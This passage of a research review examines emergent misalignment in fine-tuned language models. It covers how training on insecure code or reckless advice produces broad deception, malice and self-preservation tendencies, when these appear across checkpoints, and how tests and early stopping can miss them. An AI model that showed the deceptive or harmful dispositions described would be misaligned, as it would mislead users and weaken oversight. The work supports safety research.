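### Is the fourth power right?

The proof has a gap at short times. Its approximation of the safety loss omits terms of order t³, which are larger than terms of order t⁴ when t is small. If the first update has no first-order effect on safe answers, the t³ term must vanish, because safety cannot rise above its assumed maximum. A fourth-power law is therefore still plausible, but other terms of order t⁴ then appear and could partly cancel the one in the theory. Rotation of the sensitive directions during training also subtracts a term of order t²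 from the drift, so the coupling must be strong enough to outweigh it.

The accompanying experiments measure the sensitivity matrix F and its overlap with the total weight change from fine-tuning. They do not measure the t⁴ curve. They compare finished models instead of successive checkpoints, and the researchers found that calculating the coupling strength required too much computation.

They compressed each module's gradients to 4,096 numbers, estimated F from 100 safe answers, and found that a few directions dominated. This supports the first assumption, but an estimate from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was certain.

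They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. For each run they calculated an overlap score, vᵀFv, where v is the compressed weight change. With full fine-tuning, harmful data and bad advice generally produced higher overlap than benign data. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected for their tendency to break safety. Training on this set raised Llama's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70, but its overlap did not stand out from that of the benign sets.

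With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness. The researchers suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original F does not capture. This is a serious limitation because most emergent misalignment experiments use LoRA.

The harmfulness ratings also suggest that training does not inevitably make a model more harmful. Llama scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics. Full fine-tuning on the same mathematics raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.86 it reached after training on bad medical advice. The model and the training method seem to matter as much as any general effect of training.

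Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, separately tested the idea of a sharp, sensitive subspace. They also found safety concentrated in a few directions, with the top one holding 49% of the measured curvature, compared with 27% for science questions. But safety training had made this curvature about a hundred times smaller across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one module of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. On this evidence, fine-tuning creates the sharpness, whereas the fourth-power theory assumes that the aligned model starts in a sharp region. Damage could then grow faster than the fourth power.

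Those numbers may have a simpler explanation. The curvature estimate squares the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, and that gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes more certain. Raising a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 alone reduces the squared gradient about a hundredfold. Weaker refusals could likewise have caused the later sharpening instead of resulting from it, although this would not explain why the sharpening appears mainly in the last layers.

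Initial orthogonality is also in doubt, because *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* disputes that safety has its own weight directions, separate from general learning. If safety shares its directions with ordinary skills, fine-tuning will often overlap with them from the first step, and the milder t² law applies.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the drift. It defines a "danger" direction as the weight change produced by training on harmful answers, then tracks how far benign LoRA fine-tuning moves the weights along it. In Qwen3-8B, the drift rose quickly from 0 to 6 while a safety score fell from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. This does not match the theory's t² drift, which should accelerate, although the danger direction is not the same as the theory's sensitive subspace.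 Llama-2 showed a similar two-stage decline in safety, but Llama-3.1 declined more evenly on one of its two datasets.

A slowing drift can still cause a sudden collapse if behaviour responds to it unevenly. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how one training step changes the probability p of an aligned answer, assuming that the kernel stays relatively stable. The change contains a factor p(1 − p), which is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so the same push changes p about 25 times as much at 0.5 as at 0.99. If the log-odds fall by 1 per unit of time from p = 0.99, p falls by 6 percentage points over the first two units and by 53 over the next three.

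Guo and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's internal signal for refusing harmful requests still rose through the layers, but its signal for complying rose higher. A small shift in the balance between them is enough to turn a refusal into compliance. This is compatible with the explanation that onset looks sudden because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. That explanation seems better supported than the fourth-power law, and it also favours short training. It also means that a model's replies can look almost normal after much of the underlying drift has happened.

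### Grokking and epoch-wise double descent

Grokking is the best-known case of behaviour changing long after the training loss is low. A small network trained on part of a modular arithmetic table can fit every training example, fail on the other entries for hundreds of times as long as the fitting took, and then learn to fill them in correctly. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, usually makes this improvement happen sooner.

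A common explanation is that the network first memorizes and later finds a general rule that needs smaller weights. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, giving each input a score of 1 through its private feature takes weights of squared length 100, while using the shared feature alone takes 11. Once the loss is low, weight decay or the maximum-margin bias favours the solution with smaller weights. The delay arises when that solution is also harder to find, unlike in the 100-input example, where gradient descent learns the shared feature first.

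Broad misalignment could develop as grokking does if a general bad character is a more efficient way to produce the trained answers than a rule confined to one subject. The finding that broad harmful solutions are more stable and have lower loss than narrow ones is some evidence for this. But the analogy is limited, because grokking usually takes many passes over a small dataset, while several misalignment experiments use only one pass. Grokking also requires the general solution to be slow to find, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe the broad harmful solution as easy to reach.

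In epoch-wise double descent, the error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again during a single training run, most clearly when some training labels are wrong. A linear model that learns three patterns at different speeds can show this. In this example, two true patterns add to the error until the model learns them. The fast one (eigenvalue 1) adds 1 and the slow one (eigenvalue 0.01) adds 0.5. A noise pattern of intermediate speed (eigenvalue 0.1) adds 0.5 once the model has fitted it. The total error is 1.50 at the start, 0.51 at t = 3, 0.73 at t = 30 and 0.50 at t = 300.

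A developer who stopped at the first rise would do almost as well here as one who trained a hundred times longer. The example is more useful as a warning about measurement. Off-task harm also combines the effects of patterns learned at different speeds, so it may not rise steadily, and a clean checkpoint late in a run does not guarantee that the next will be clean. Double descent is usually caused by fitting wrong labels, which has little to do with consistently harmful data.

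*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes fine-tuning with a penalty on internal features that drive emergent misalignment. Misalignment stayed low for one epoch but returned with further epochs. Tests suggested that the harmful signal was already present at or before the penalized layer, so the chosen features probably did not cover every way the model could produce the behaviour. The delay was artificial, because the penalty blocked the quickest way to learn the behaviour and the model learned it a slower way as training continued.

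## What checkpoint experiments on language models found

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest study to track both task learning and broad misalignment across checkpoints. Their models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, but models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned almost at once.

### Insecure code

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models from four families, ranging in size from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained each model once on insecure code and, separately, once on secure code, then repeated both runs with a second random seed, which changes random details such as the order of the examples. One model lacks data for the second seed, which leaves 23 comparisons.

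The test of broad behaviour uses 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception, power seeking and self-preservation. This format works for both base models, which have had no post-training, and finished assistants. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The alignment gap is the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's. A second judge scored 100 of the completions and differed from the first by 2.3 points on average. Individual scores are therefore rough, but averages over 720 completions are steadier.

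The gap was statistically significant in seven of the 23 comparisons. It was significant with both seeds for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and with only one seed for three other models. Larger models tended to have larger gaps.

GPT-4o also became misaligned, but Schreiber and Goldstein had no saved checkpoints for it. They tried to create some by fine-tuning on successive slices of the data. Small slices produced no measurable change and large ones skipped over the transition, so they tested a lower learning rate instead.

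For the open models, they saved about eight checkpoints per run. (The paper gives the spacing as five steps, though most of the steps it reports are multiples of four.) In each affected run, they found the latest checkpoint without a significant gap. They measured task learning on held-out coding prompts, as the share of the eventual fall in code security that had already happened. For example, if the security score fell from 90 to 10 over the run and was 18 at some checkpoint, the model would have learned 90% of the task by then.

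| Model | Task learned at the safe checkpoint, first seed | Task learned at the safe checkpoint, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.3% (step 8) | 100% (step 8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.6% (step 24) | 75.1% (step 12) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Run not affected | 98.5% (step 36) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Run not affected | 87.2% (step 28) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Run not affected | 100% (step 32) |

On average, the safe checkpoint kept 93% of the task learning, and in five of the seven runs it kept at least 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the clearest case. By step 8 it had seen 1,024 examples, 19% of the data, and had nearly finished learning to write insecure code. With the first seed, its alignment gap stayed near zero until step 8, then grew to 3.06 points.

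The 93% is probably somewhat optimistic, because "safe" only means that a test found no significant gap. Among the finished models, Llama-3.1-70B with the first seed had a gap of 0.99 points and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base a gap of 1.34, yet both count as unaffected because their scores varied too much for the gaps to be significant. A checkpoint could pass with a gap of similar size. Searching for the latest checkpoint that passes also favours late ones, since a single chance pass near the end is enough for a late checkpoint to be chosen.

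The results also varied with the random seed. Qwen3-235B kept 96.6% of its task performance with one seed and 75.1% with the other, so a developer couldn't safely reuse a good stopping point from one run in the next.

### Two learning orders

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the checkpoints on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In 13 runs, truthfulness fell significantly relative to the secure-code control. In 11 of these, a safe checkpoint kept at least 93% of the task learning, and 99% on average. They call this order Solve-Then-Generalize because the model first masters the narrow task and then, with further training, extends what it has learned to other behaviour.

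Early stopping failed in the other two runs. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the second seed had its latest safe checkpoint at step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the task. Llama-3.1-70B with the first seed had its latest safe checkpoint at step 12, when it had learned 0.0%. Schreiber and Goldstein call this order, in which the unwanted behaviour appears before the model has learned much of the task, Generalize-First. They suggest that the model learns something general, such as "be deceptive", and that writing insecure code follows as a special case. In the DeepSeek run, code security and truthfulness fell together, with a correlation of 0.89 across checkpoints.

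The two orders resemble the two kinds of linear model, one with separate patterns and the other with one shared feature. Schreiber and Goldstein treat the orders as ends of a spectrum, and real training runs can fall in between.

Neither the model nor the dataset determines the order, because early stopping worked in each failed run's counterpart with the other seed. In those counterparts, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base kept 100% of the task at step 20, and Llama-3.1-70B kept 93.2% at step 32. One unlucky measurement can't explain the failures, because every later checkpoint in the failed runs was also significantly less truthful than the control.

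The kernel explanation does not easily account for this. In a kernel model trained with small steps, the seed should make little difference, because the data and the pretrained weights stay the same. Either the networks' features changed in ways that amplified small early differences, or accidents in the control runs affected the comparison.

The order also depends on which behaviour the test measures. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run lost its truthfulness after step 3 but kept its general alignment until step 36, by which point it had learned 98.5% of the task. A developer who checked only general alignment would have stopped at step 36 and kept a model that had been less truthful than its control for most of the run.

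Schreiber and Goldstein propose that behaviours closest to the training task degrade first. Slipping security holes into code without mentioning them is a kind of deception, so truthfulness should decline before general alignment. Truthfulness declined in 13 runs and general alignment in seven. The decline in truthfulness also followed task learning more closely, with an average correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.07 for general alignment. The timing supports the proposal less well. In the five runs where both declined, truthfulness lasted longer than general alignment in three and equally long in one. Only the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run had the predicted order.

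### Medical advice

The results were much worse when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became significantly misaligned on the 240 sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. The other 11 each had one within the first four steps, compared with an average of step 21 in the affected code runs.

On average, 38.6% of the total drop in training loss had occurred by the safe checkpoints. The figure ranged from 4.4% for Qwen3-30B-Base to 72.4% for GPT-OSS-120B.

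Truthfulness held up better. It fell significantly in seven of the 12 models, and six of those seven had a safe checkpoint, which came on average after 88.1% of the fall in loss. Schreiber and Goldstein report that four of the six (67%) reached at least 90%. But the model with no safe checkpoint is also a failure, so the rate is four of seven.

One example is a model that writes realistic bad advice for testing medical students but grades the students' answers honestly. Based on the reported results, early stopping could often preserve the honest grading. But the model would already be broadly misaligned at the checkpoint where training stopped, which makes it a doubtful choice for the job.

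The percentages for code and medicine aren't directly comparable, because the medical ones measure training loss rather than a held-out task score. A model that already gave reckless advice in almost every answer could still lower its loss by learning the wording, so the medical models may have learned more of the task by step 4 than their loss suggests. The "never avoidable at 90%" result therefore applies only to loss, and no one has measured how much task performance is given up by stopping at step 4.

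The test may also explain part of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless advice to patients overlaps with sentences about harm and human safety. Under the stricter definition from Domingues and colleagues, which excludes prompts and content from the training domain, some of the misalignment counted here might be the trained behaviour itself.

How misalignment spreads seems to depend on the form of the training task as well as its topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* describes an experiment that crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad answers from one combination at a time and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same topic. Training on bad medical advice would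 therefore tend to affect the model's financial advice more than its medical summaries. Many everyday questions to an assistant are requests for advice and few are requests for code, so training on bad advice should affect more of the model's ordinary behaviour than training on bad code.

Other small models show the same contrast. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code in one run and on subtly wrong professional advice in another. Afterwards, 4.0% of the first model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 29.2% of the second's. They also trained four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same prompts. Misalignment rates were between 7.4% and 26.4% after the dangerous advice and at most 0.46% after the safe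 answers, so ordinary damage from fine-tuning can't explain the effect of bad advice.

### Does misalignment simply follow the training loss?

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B and a smaller model, Phi-4, on insecure code, several kinds of bad advice and chemistry answers from an internet forum. In most cases misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell, roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss, and they found no sign of a long harmless stage. They also report in their presentation slides that the misalignment scores fluctuated more at low losses.

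A logarithmic relationship between loss and misalignment means that much of the misalignment appears late in training. Suppose the loss halves four times, from 1.6 to 0.1, and each halving adds the same amount of misalignment. After two halvings the loss is 0.4, so it has completed 80% of its fall, but only half of the misalignment has appeared. Researchers who applied a significance test to such a run would find nothing at first and then an apparent onset, even though misalignment rose smoothly.

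This narrows the disagreement with Schreiber and Goldstein but doesn't remove it. In the example, a model that had completed 90% of its fall in loss would already have about two thirds of its final misalignment, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost none when it had learned 93% of its task. The two results are consistent only if the model mastered insecure code while its loss was still well above its final value. That is plausible, since reproducing the exact text of the training answers is harder than including a security hole. However, neither study reports both measures for the same checkpoints.

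Zhang and colleagues' plots also use final losses, so they seem to compare finished runs instead of successive checkpoints of one run. A trend can be steady across runs even if the effect appears only after a delay within each run.

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether a different learning-rate schedule could produce a better-aligned model at the same loss. They tried 29 schedules, all on one version of Qwen2.5-32B and one dataset of risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest such advantage.

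On the 24 questions most often used in this field, the largest advantage was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. It was only about 2 points on 320 harmful requests and about 4 on 200 general questions, so the larger value was probably mostly noise.

Loss predicted alignment well on the harmful requests, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.84 for two scores. On the general questions the correlation was 0.51, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between runs. Loss clearly doesn't explain all the variation, though the rest may be noise from sampling answers. Zhang and colleagues also say that the schedules may all have led to similar solutions. If so, the experiment would not show what a truly different solution could achieve.

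Training loss can track misalignment within one dataset, but the relationship doesn't carry over to others. Nghiem and colleagues used four datasets to fit a rule that predicts a model's misalignment rate from its training loss, then applied the rule to 468 checkpoints from three new datasets. It missed 47% of the checkpoints with a misalignment rate above 6% and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. A developer therefore can't choose a stopping point based on the loss at which an earlier run became misaligned.

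### Hallucination before malicious answers

A broad change may happen in stages, and an early, milder stage could serve as a warning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for such a stage by testing Qwen2.5-7B every two steps during fine-tuning. They used medical and mathematical datasets, each in a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (made-up facts) and for "evil" (an intention to harm or manipulate).

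In the misaligned medical runs, hallucination rose from step 2 and peaked at about 95. Malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, after 3% to 4% of training. By step 20 the evil score was 31 in the mild version and 47 in the strong one. Malice stayed near zero throughout the runs on normal data.

Park and colleagues report a delay of 18 to 22 checkpoints between the two, which would be 36 to 44 steps. That is hard to reconcile with their onset times, which are only 12 to 14 steps (six to seven checkpoints) apart. The longer figure may refer to some other point on the curves. In either case, the warning comes very early in the run and leaves little time to act on it.

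It is also unclear what the warning measures. Bad medical advice is full of false claims, so a model that makes things up is largely doing what it was trained to do. The delay could then be a small instance of Solve-Then-Generalize, with hallucination as a proxy for learning the task. Park and colleagues prefer the explanation that making things up only requires relaxing a restraint added in post-training, while malice requires reversing the model's character. They did not measure task learning separately or test early stopping, so the experiment can't show whether a model stopped before step 14 would have performed the task well.

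In the mathematical runs, the hallucination score also rose above 60, but the evil score stayed below 0.75. Stopping these runs when hallucination rose would therefore have been unnecessary for preventing malice. Coherence on the prompts that test for malice fell by 25% in the medical domain and by less than 3.5% in mathematics, so part of the medical result may reflect generally worse answers.

### Response length and a false signal in the weights

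In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show how an accidental feature of the data can distort experiments like these. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then good financial advice, then risky advice again, for about 700 steps each time. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

The first phase misaligned the model, as expected. The second seemed to remove the misalignment within five steps, or 40 examples, and the third did not bring it back. It looked as though brief training on good data could protect a model permanently.

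However, the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the third phase did misalign the model again, and much of the apparent speed of the recovery disappeared. Length therefore explains the recovery but not the original misalignment, which they reproduced.

The finding matters for any study that compares a misaligned model with a control. Domingues et al. and Nghiem et al. use the same prompts for both, which keeps the topic constant but doesn't guarantee answers of the same length. If bad answers are shorter or blunter than good ones, some of the gap between the models may come from style. A change in style could also appear at a different point in training from a change in character.

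Rao and colleagues also checked a proposed warning sign. Earlier work had reported that the path of the weights turns sharply around the time a model becomes misaligned. To detect such a turn, Rao and colleagues compared the weights at each step with those five steps before and five steps after. The two differences point in opposite directions if training moves in a straight line, giving a cosine similarity of −1, and in the same direction if it doubles back, giving +1.

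A spike appeared near step 200 of the first phase, but the model's answers did not change at that point. No spike appeared in the later phases, although the model's behaviour changed again. The similarity rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse. These results cover one model and essentially one kind of data, so a signal in the weights might still work elsewhere, but a sharp turn is not reliable evidence that a model has just become misaligned.

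### Where the disagreement comes from

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the apparent order of learning:

| Study | Models | Training data | Spacing of tests | Measure of broad change | Measure of task learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models, 4B to 671B | Insecure code, medical advice | 4 to 5 of about 43 steps | Gap from control on 240 sentences | Held-out score (code), training loss (medicine) |
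| Zhang and colleagues | Two 32B models and Phi-4 | Code, advice, chemistry answers | Mostly finished runs | Alignment and harmlessness scores | Training loss |
| Park and colleagues | One 7B model | Medicine, mathematics | 2 of about 420 to 560 steps | Evil score | None |
| Rao and colleagues | One 14B model | Mainly financial advice | 25 of about 700 steps | Misaligned answers to eight questions | None |
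| Nghiem and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 9B | Code, advice and others | 10 of about 120 steps | Misaligned share of answers | Training loss |

Training data is probably the main reason the results differ. Zhang and colleagues ran their schedule experiment on financial advice. The nearest equivalent in Schreiber and Goldstein's work is medical advice, and early stopping also failed to prevent broad misalignment there. Park and colleagues' medical runs agree with both, since malice appeared within the first few per cent of training. Almost all the evidence for a long harmless interval comes from models trained on insecure code.

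Model size is a less convincing explanation, because misalignment appeared early at every size from 4 billion to 671 billion weights in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs. Size and data are still partly confounded, since six of the seven affected code runs used models with at least 70 billion weights, while the other groups used much smaller ones.

Using a control can change when misalignment appears to begin. Suppose that by step 8 an insecure-code model and its secure-code control have each lost one point of alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein would record a gap of zero, but a study without a control would record a decline. Zhang and colleagues found that even the highest-voted chemistry answers from their forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most down-voted ones, so part of the steady decline they observed may be a general effect of fine-tuning that a control would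 have removed.

The choice of questions has a similar effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's test of GPT-4o, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models was 32 points on a question about the model's wish, but 2 points on a message from a user who had had enough of her husband. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports more generally that prompts that leave more room for a coherent harmful answer get more such answers. A study that relies on open questions about wishes and power will probably detect misalignment at an earlier checkpoint than one that relies on everyday requests.

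Models with the same misalignment rate can also differ in which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues compared the rate on the standard eight questions with separate scores for eight behaviours, across 104 combinations of model and dataset. The rate correlated well with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84). But among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable change. The largest differences were most often in deception. Training on one set of misaligned mathematics answers gave an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but a shift of 0.31 in deception. A checkpoint could likewise show no misalignment on those questions even though its behaviour had changed.

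Widely spaced checkpoints also make it harder to tell whether models learn the task before they become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints are about 500 to 600 examples apart, so when their medical models fail after step 4, the models may have learned the task and become misaligned at the same time, or one shortly after the other. Park and colleagues tested often enough to separate two early changes, but they have no task score to compare with the malicious answers.

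To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to train the same models on both code and advice, test them every few steps, score the task on held-out prompts and use controls with answers of matching length. None of the five studies does all of this, so it is still unknown whether training on bad advice leaves any useful interval before the broad change.

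## How to choose a stopping point and test it

Even when a model learns its task well before its character changes, the developer has to find the interval between the two. Developers usually hold back some task examples and stop training when the loss on them begins to rise. This method cannot detect changes in behaviour outside the task, and it can also stop training at the wrong point for the task itself.

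### What held-out loss measures

Held-out loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to the answers in the held-out examples. Two models that respond identically to coding requests have the same held-out loss on code, even if one threatens people in conversation. If the training answers are harmful, the held-out answers are harmful too, so the loss falls as the model gets better at producing them. The theoretical stopping rule for kernel models has the same limitation.

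O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that held-out loss can also be a poor measure of task performance. They fine-tuned two models of about 8 billion weights each on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, for one, two, four or eight epochs. In every case the held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. But the quality of the models' work, as scored by a judge built for each task, held steady or improved through eight epochs.

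Held-out loss and the judge's score can diverge because the loss penalizes a model that has become certain of one good wording when the held-out answer uses another. A judge that reads the finished text need not penalize that certainty. However, the judge was not independent of the training, because each training answer was refined until it passed the same evaluation.

The extra epochs also did harm that neither measure captured. One model trained on a customer-support task scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Choosing the checkpoint by held-out loss would have avoided most of that decline, but only by coincidence. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the loss of general ability should limit the number of epochs.

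Held-out loss is still useful for comparing one-epoch runs of the same model on the same task, where lower loss generally went with higher judged quality.

Their study also suggests that a checkpoint saved partway through a long run may behave differently from the final model of a shorter run that ends at the same step. They trained a separate model for each number of epochs, with a learning rate that decayed towards the end of each run. A checkpoint saved at epoch two of an eight-epoch run would have missed that decay, which seems to matter. In a single comparison over eight epochs, a constant learning rate gave about the same held-out loss as a decaying one (0.13 versus 0.14) but a much lower IFEval score (0.15 versus 0.39). Developers should therefore test the exact model they intend to deploy.

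### Testing for off-task change directly

A direct test compares the fine-tuned model with a control at every checkpoint. Ideally, the control trains on the same prompts, paired with good answers of similar length, and uses the same settings and random seed.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why the original model is not a good enough reference. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 79% after training on correct medical advice. The test had only 35 requests, so the drop may be due to chance. If the drop is real, a developer who compared a model trained on bad advice with just the original would wrongly attribute the whole decline in refusals to the bad advice.

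Developers still need to compare the result with the original model to decide whether it is acceptable, because comparing it with a control won't reveal harm that both models share. A developer who doesn't know that the data are flawed won't have a corrected version to train a control on, so a model trained on different, harmless data is probably the best substitute.

The off-task prompts should cover several behaviours, and each behaviour should be scored separately. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that an overall score across seven behaviours did not change, although self-interested behaviour had clearly increased. Domingues and colleagues drop a behaviour from the comparison if fewer than 100 of its prompts lie outside the training domain.

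Testing many behaviours at many checkpoints creates many chances to find, or overlook, a difference. Eight behaviours at eight checkpoints make 64 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about three would be significant even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. A developer who decides afterwards which comparisons matter can justify almost any stopping point. Developers should therefore fix the prompts, the judge, the statistical test, the largest acceptable gap and the lowest acceptable task score before training starts.

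### How large an effect can 720 responses hide?

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. At the 5% level, a test has 80% power to detect a gap of 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the measured gap.

Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 responses per model, three to each of 240 prompts, each scored from 0 to 10. On GPT-4o, their insecure-code and secure-code models differed by 1.34 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.24. If all 720 responses were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 2.24 × √(2/720) = 0.118, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect would be 0.33 points.

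Three responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent understates the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt recovers some precision, because a prompt that lowers one model's score often lowers the other's.

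Suppose that half of the variance in scores (2.5 out of 5) comes from differences between prompts and half from differences between responses to the same prompt, and that the two models' average scores on each prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The between-prompt part of the gap's variance is then 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.5. Miller's formula gives

standard error = √[(2.5 + 2.5/3 + 2.5/3) / 240] = 0.132

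so the smallest reliably detectable gap is 0.37. The same formula can compare other designs:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses per model | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 3 | 720 | 0.37 |
| 240 | 10 | 2,400 | 0.31 |
| 720 | 1 | 720 | 0.29 |

Spreading 720 responses over 720 prompts works better than collecting 2,400 responses to the original 240. A better judge might help less, because inconsistent scoring accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's experiments. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements this kind of calculation.

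A checkpoint with a true gap of 0.2 points could be one where one response in 45 has dropped from a score of 9 to 0. With a standard error of 0.132, the test would detect this gap only 33% of the time. Otherwise, the checkpoint would pass as having "no significant difference".

Some of Schreiber and Goldstein's comparisons seem to have had much less power than this. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the first seed had a gap of 1.34 points and a p-value of 0.205, which imply a standard error of about 1.06. Scores between 0 and 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5, so with 720 responses per model the standard error could not be above about 0.26. The actual figure is probably higher because the analysis excluded responses classified as code, leaving far fewer to compare. With a standard error of 1.06, the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 3 points, nearly as large as the full effect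 in DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same seed. The non-significant result for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is therefore very weak evidence that the model was unaffected.

### Why the chosen checkpoint looks better than it is

Schreiber and Goldstein search backwards from the end of the run for a safe checkpoint, which gives every late checkpoint a chance to pass by luck.

Suppose the last five checkpoints all have a true gap of 0.4 points. With a standard error of 0.132, the test detects that gap 86% of the time at each checkpoint. But if the errors at different checkpoints are independent, there is about a 53% chance (1 − 0.86⁵) that at least one of the five passes. Reusing the same prompts makes the errors partly correlated, which would lower this figure somewhat. A checkpoint passes only if its measured gap is below 0.26, and the average measured gap among those that pass is 0.19, less than half the true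 value.

Searching forwards is safer. If the developer keeps the last checkpoint before the first failure, they can choose one of the five harmful checkpoints only if the earliest of them passes, which has a probability of 14%. However, a false alarm at a clean checkpoint ends the search too soon.

Either way, the developer should test the chosen checkpoint once more, on new prompts that weren't used to choose it. The measured gap would then average 0.4 again, and the test would detect it 86% of the time. Kaplan took a similar precaution against the opposite error, overestimating a change. The preliminary run had picked out self-interest because it moved most, and retesting with new questions reduced the estimated drop from about 18 percentage points to 12.

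Even with a fresh test set, a checkpoint can pass more easily if the test is small or noisy. To prevent this, the developer sets an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest acceptable gap. The checkpoint passes only if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the gap is below that margin.

With a margin of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.132, a checkpoint passes if its measured gap is below about 0.08. A checkpoint with a true gap of 0.3 then passes 5% of the time, while one with no gap passes 74% of the time. Fewer responses would widen the interval and make the test harder to pass. With a margin of 0.2, it would take about 640 prompts with three responses each to give a checkpoint with no gap an 80% chance of passing.

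The statistics can't determine what margin is acceptable. An average is also a poor measure of rare, severe harms, so those need a separate limit on their frequency. If none of 720 independent responses is severely harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 240 at 95% confidence.

### Re-testing with harder prompts

A checkpoint can pass all of these tests and still misbehave under different conditions. Schreiber and Goldstein tested for this by giving their early-stopped models system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that told them, for example, to be evil. They compared these models with the original model, the secure-code control and the fully trained insecure-code model. They counted a response as misaligned if it scored 3 or less.

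Early stopping worked fairly well in DeepSeek-V3.1. With the "evil" prompt, 45% of the early-stopped model's responses were misaligned, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained model. With prompts that mentioned insecure or secure code, 36% to 45% of the early-stopped model's responses were misaligned, compared with 60% to 64% for the control.

Qwen3-235B did much worse. Under the malicious, evil and insecure-code prompts, 43% to 48% of the early-stopped model's responses were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the control. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early prevented misalignment from forming in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only suppressed its expression in Qwen3-235B.

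The result for DeepSeek-V3.1 is less reassuring than it looks, because 22% of its control's responses were misaligned even without an adversarial prompt. If the control trained for the full run, it took about five times as many steps as the model stopped at step 8, so general damage from fine-tuning could explain its poor results. A control also stopped at step 8 would be a fairer comparison. The 11,520 responses come to about 240 per combination of model and prompt, so the difference between 45% and 36% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

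A small drift toward harmful answers could produce the pattern in Qwen3-235B, without a hidden, fully formed bad character. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are −5 in the control and −4 in the early-stopped model. The probabilities are then 0.7% and 1.8%, and an ordinary test would probably miss the difference. If an adversarial prompt adds 4 to both log-odds, the probabilities become 27% and 50%. The same drift is now obvious because both models are on the steep part of the probability curve. Adversarial prompts are therefore useful even to a developer who doesn't expect hostile users, provided that the control gets the same prompts.

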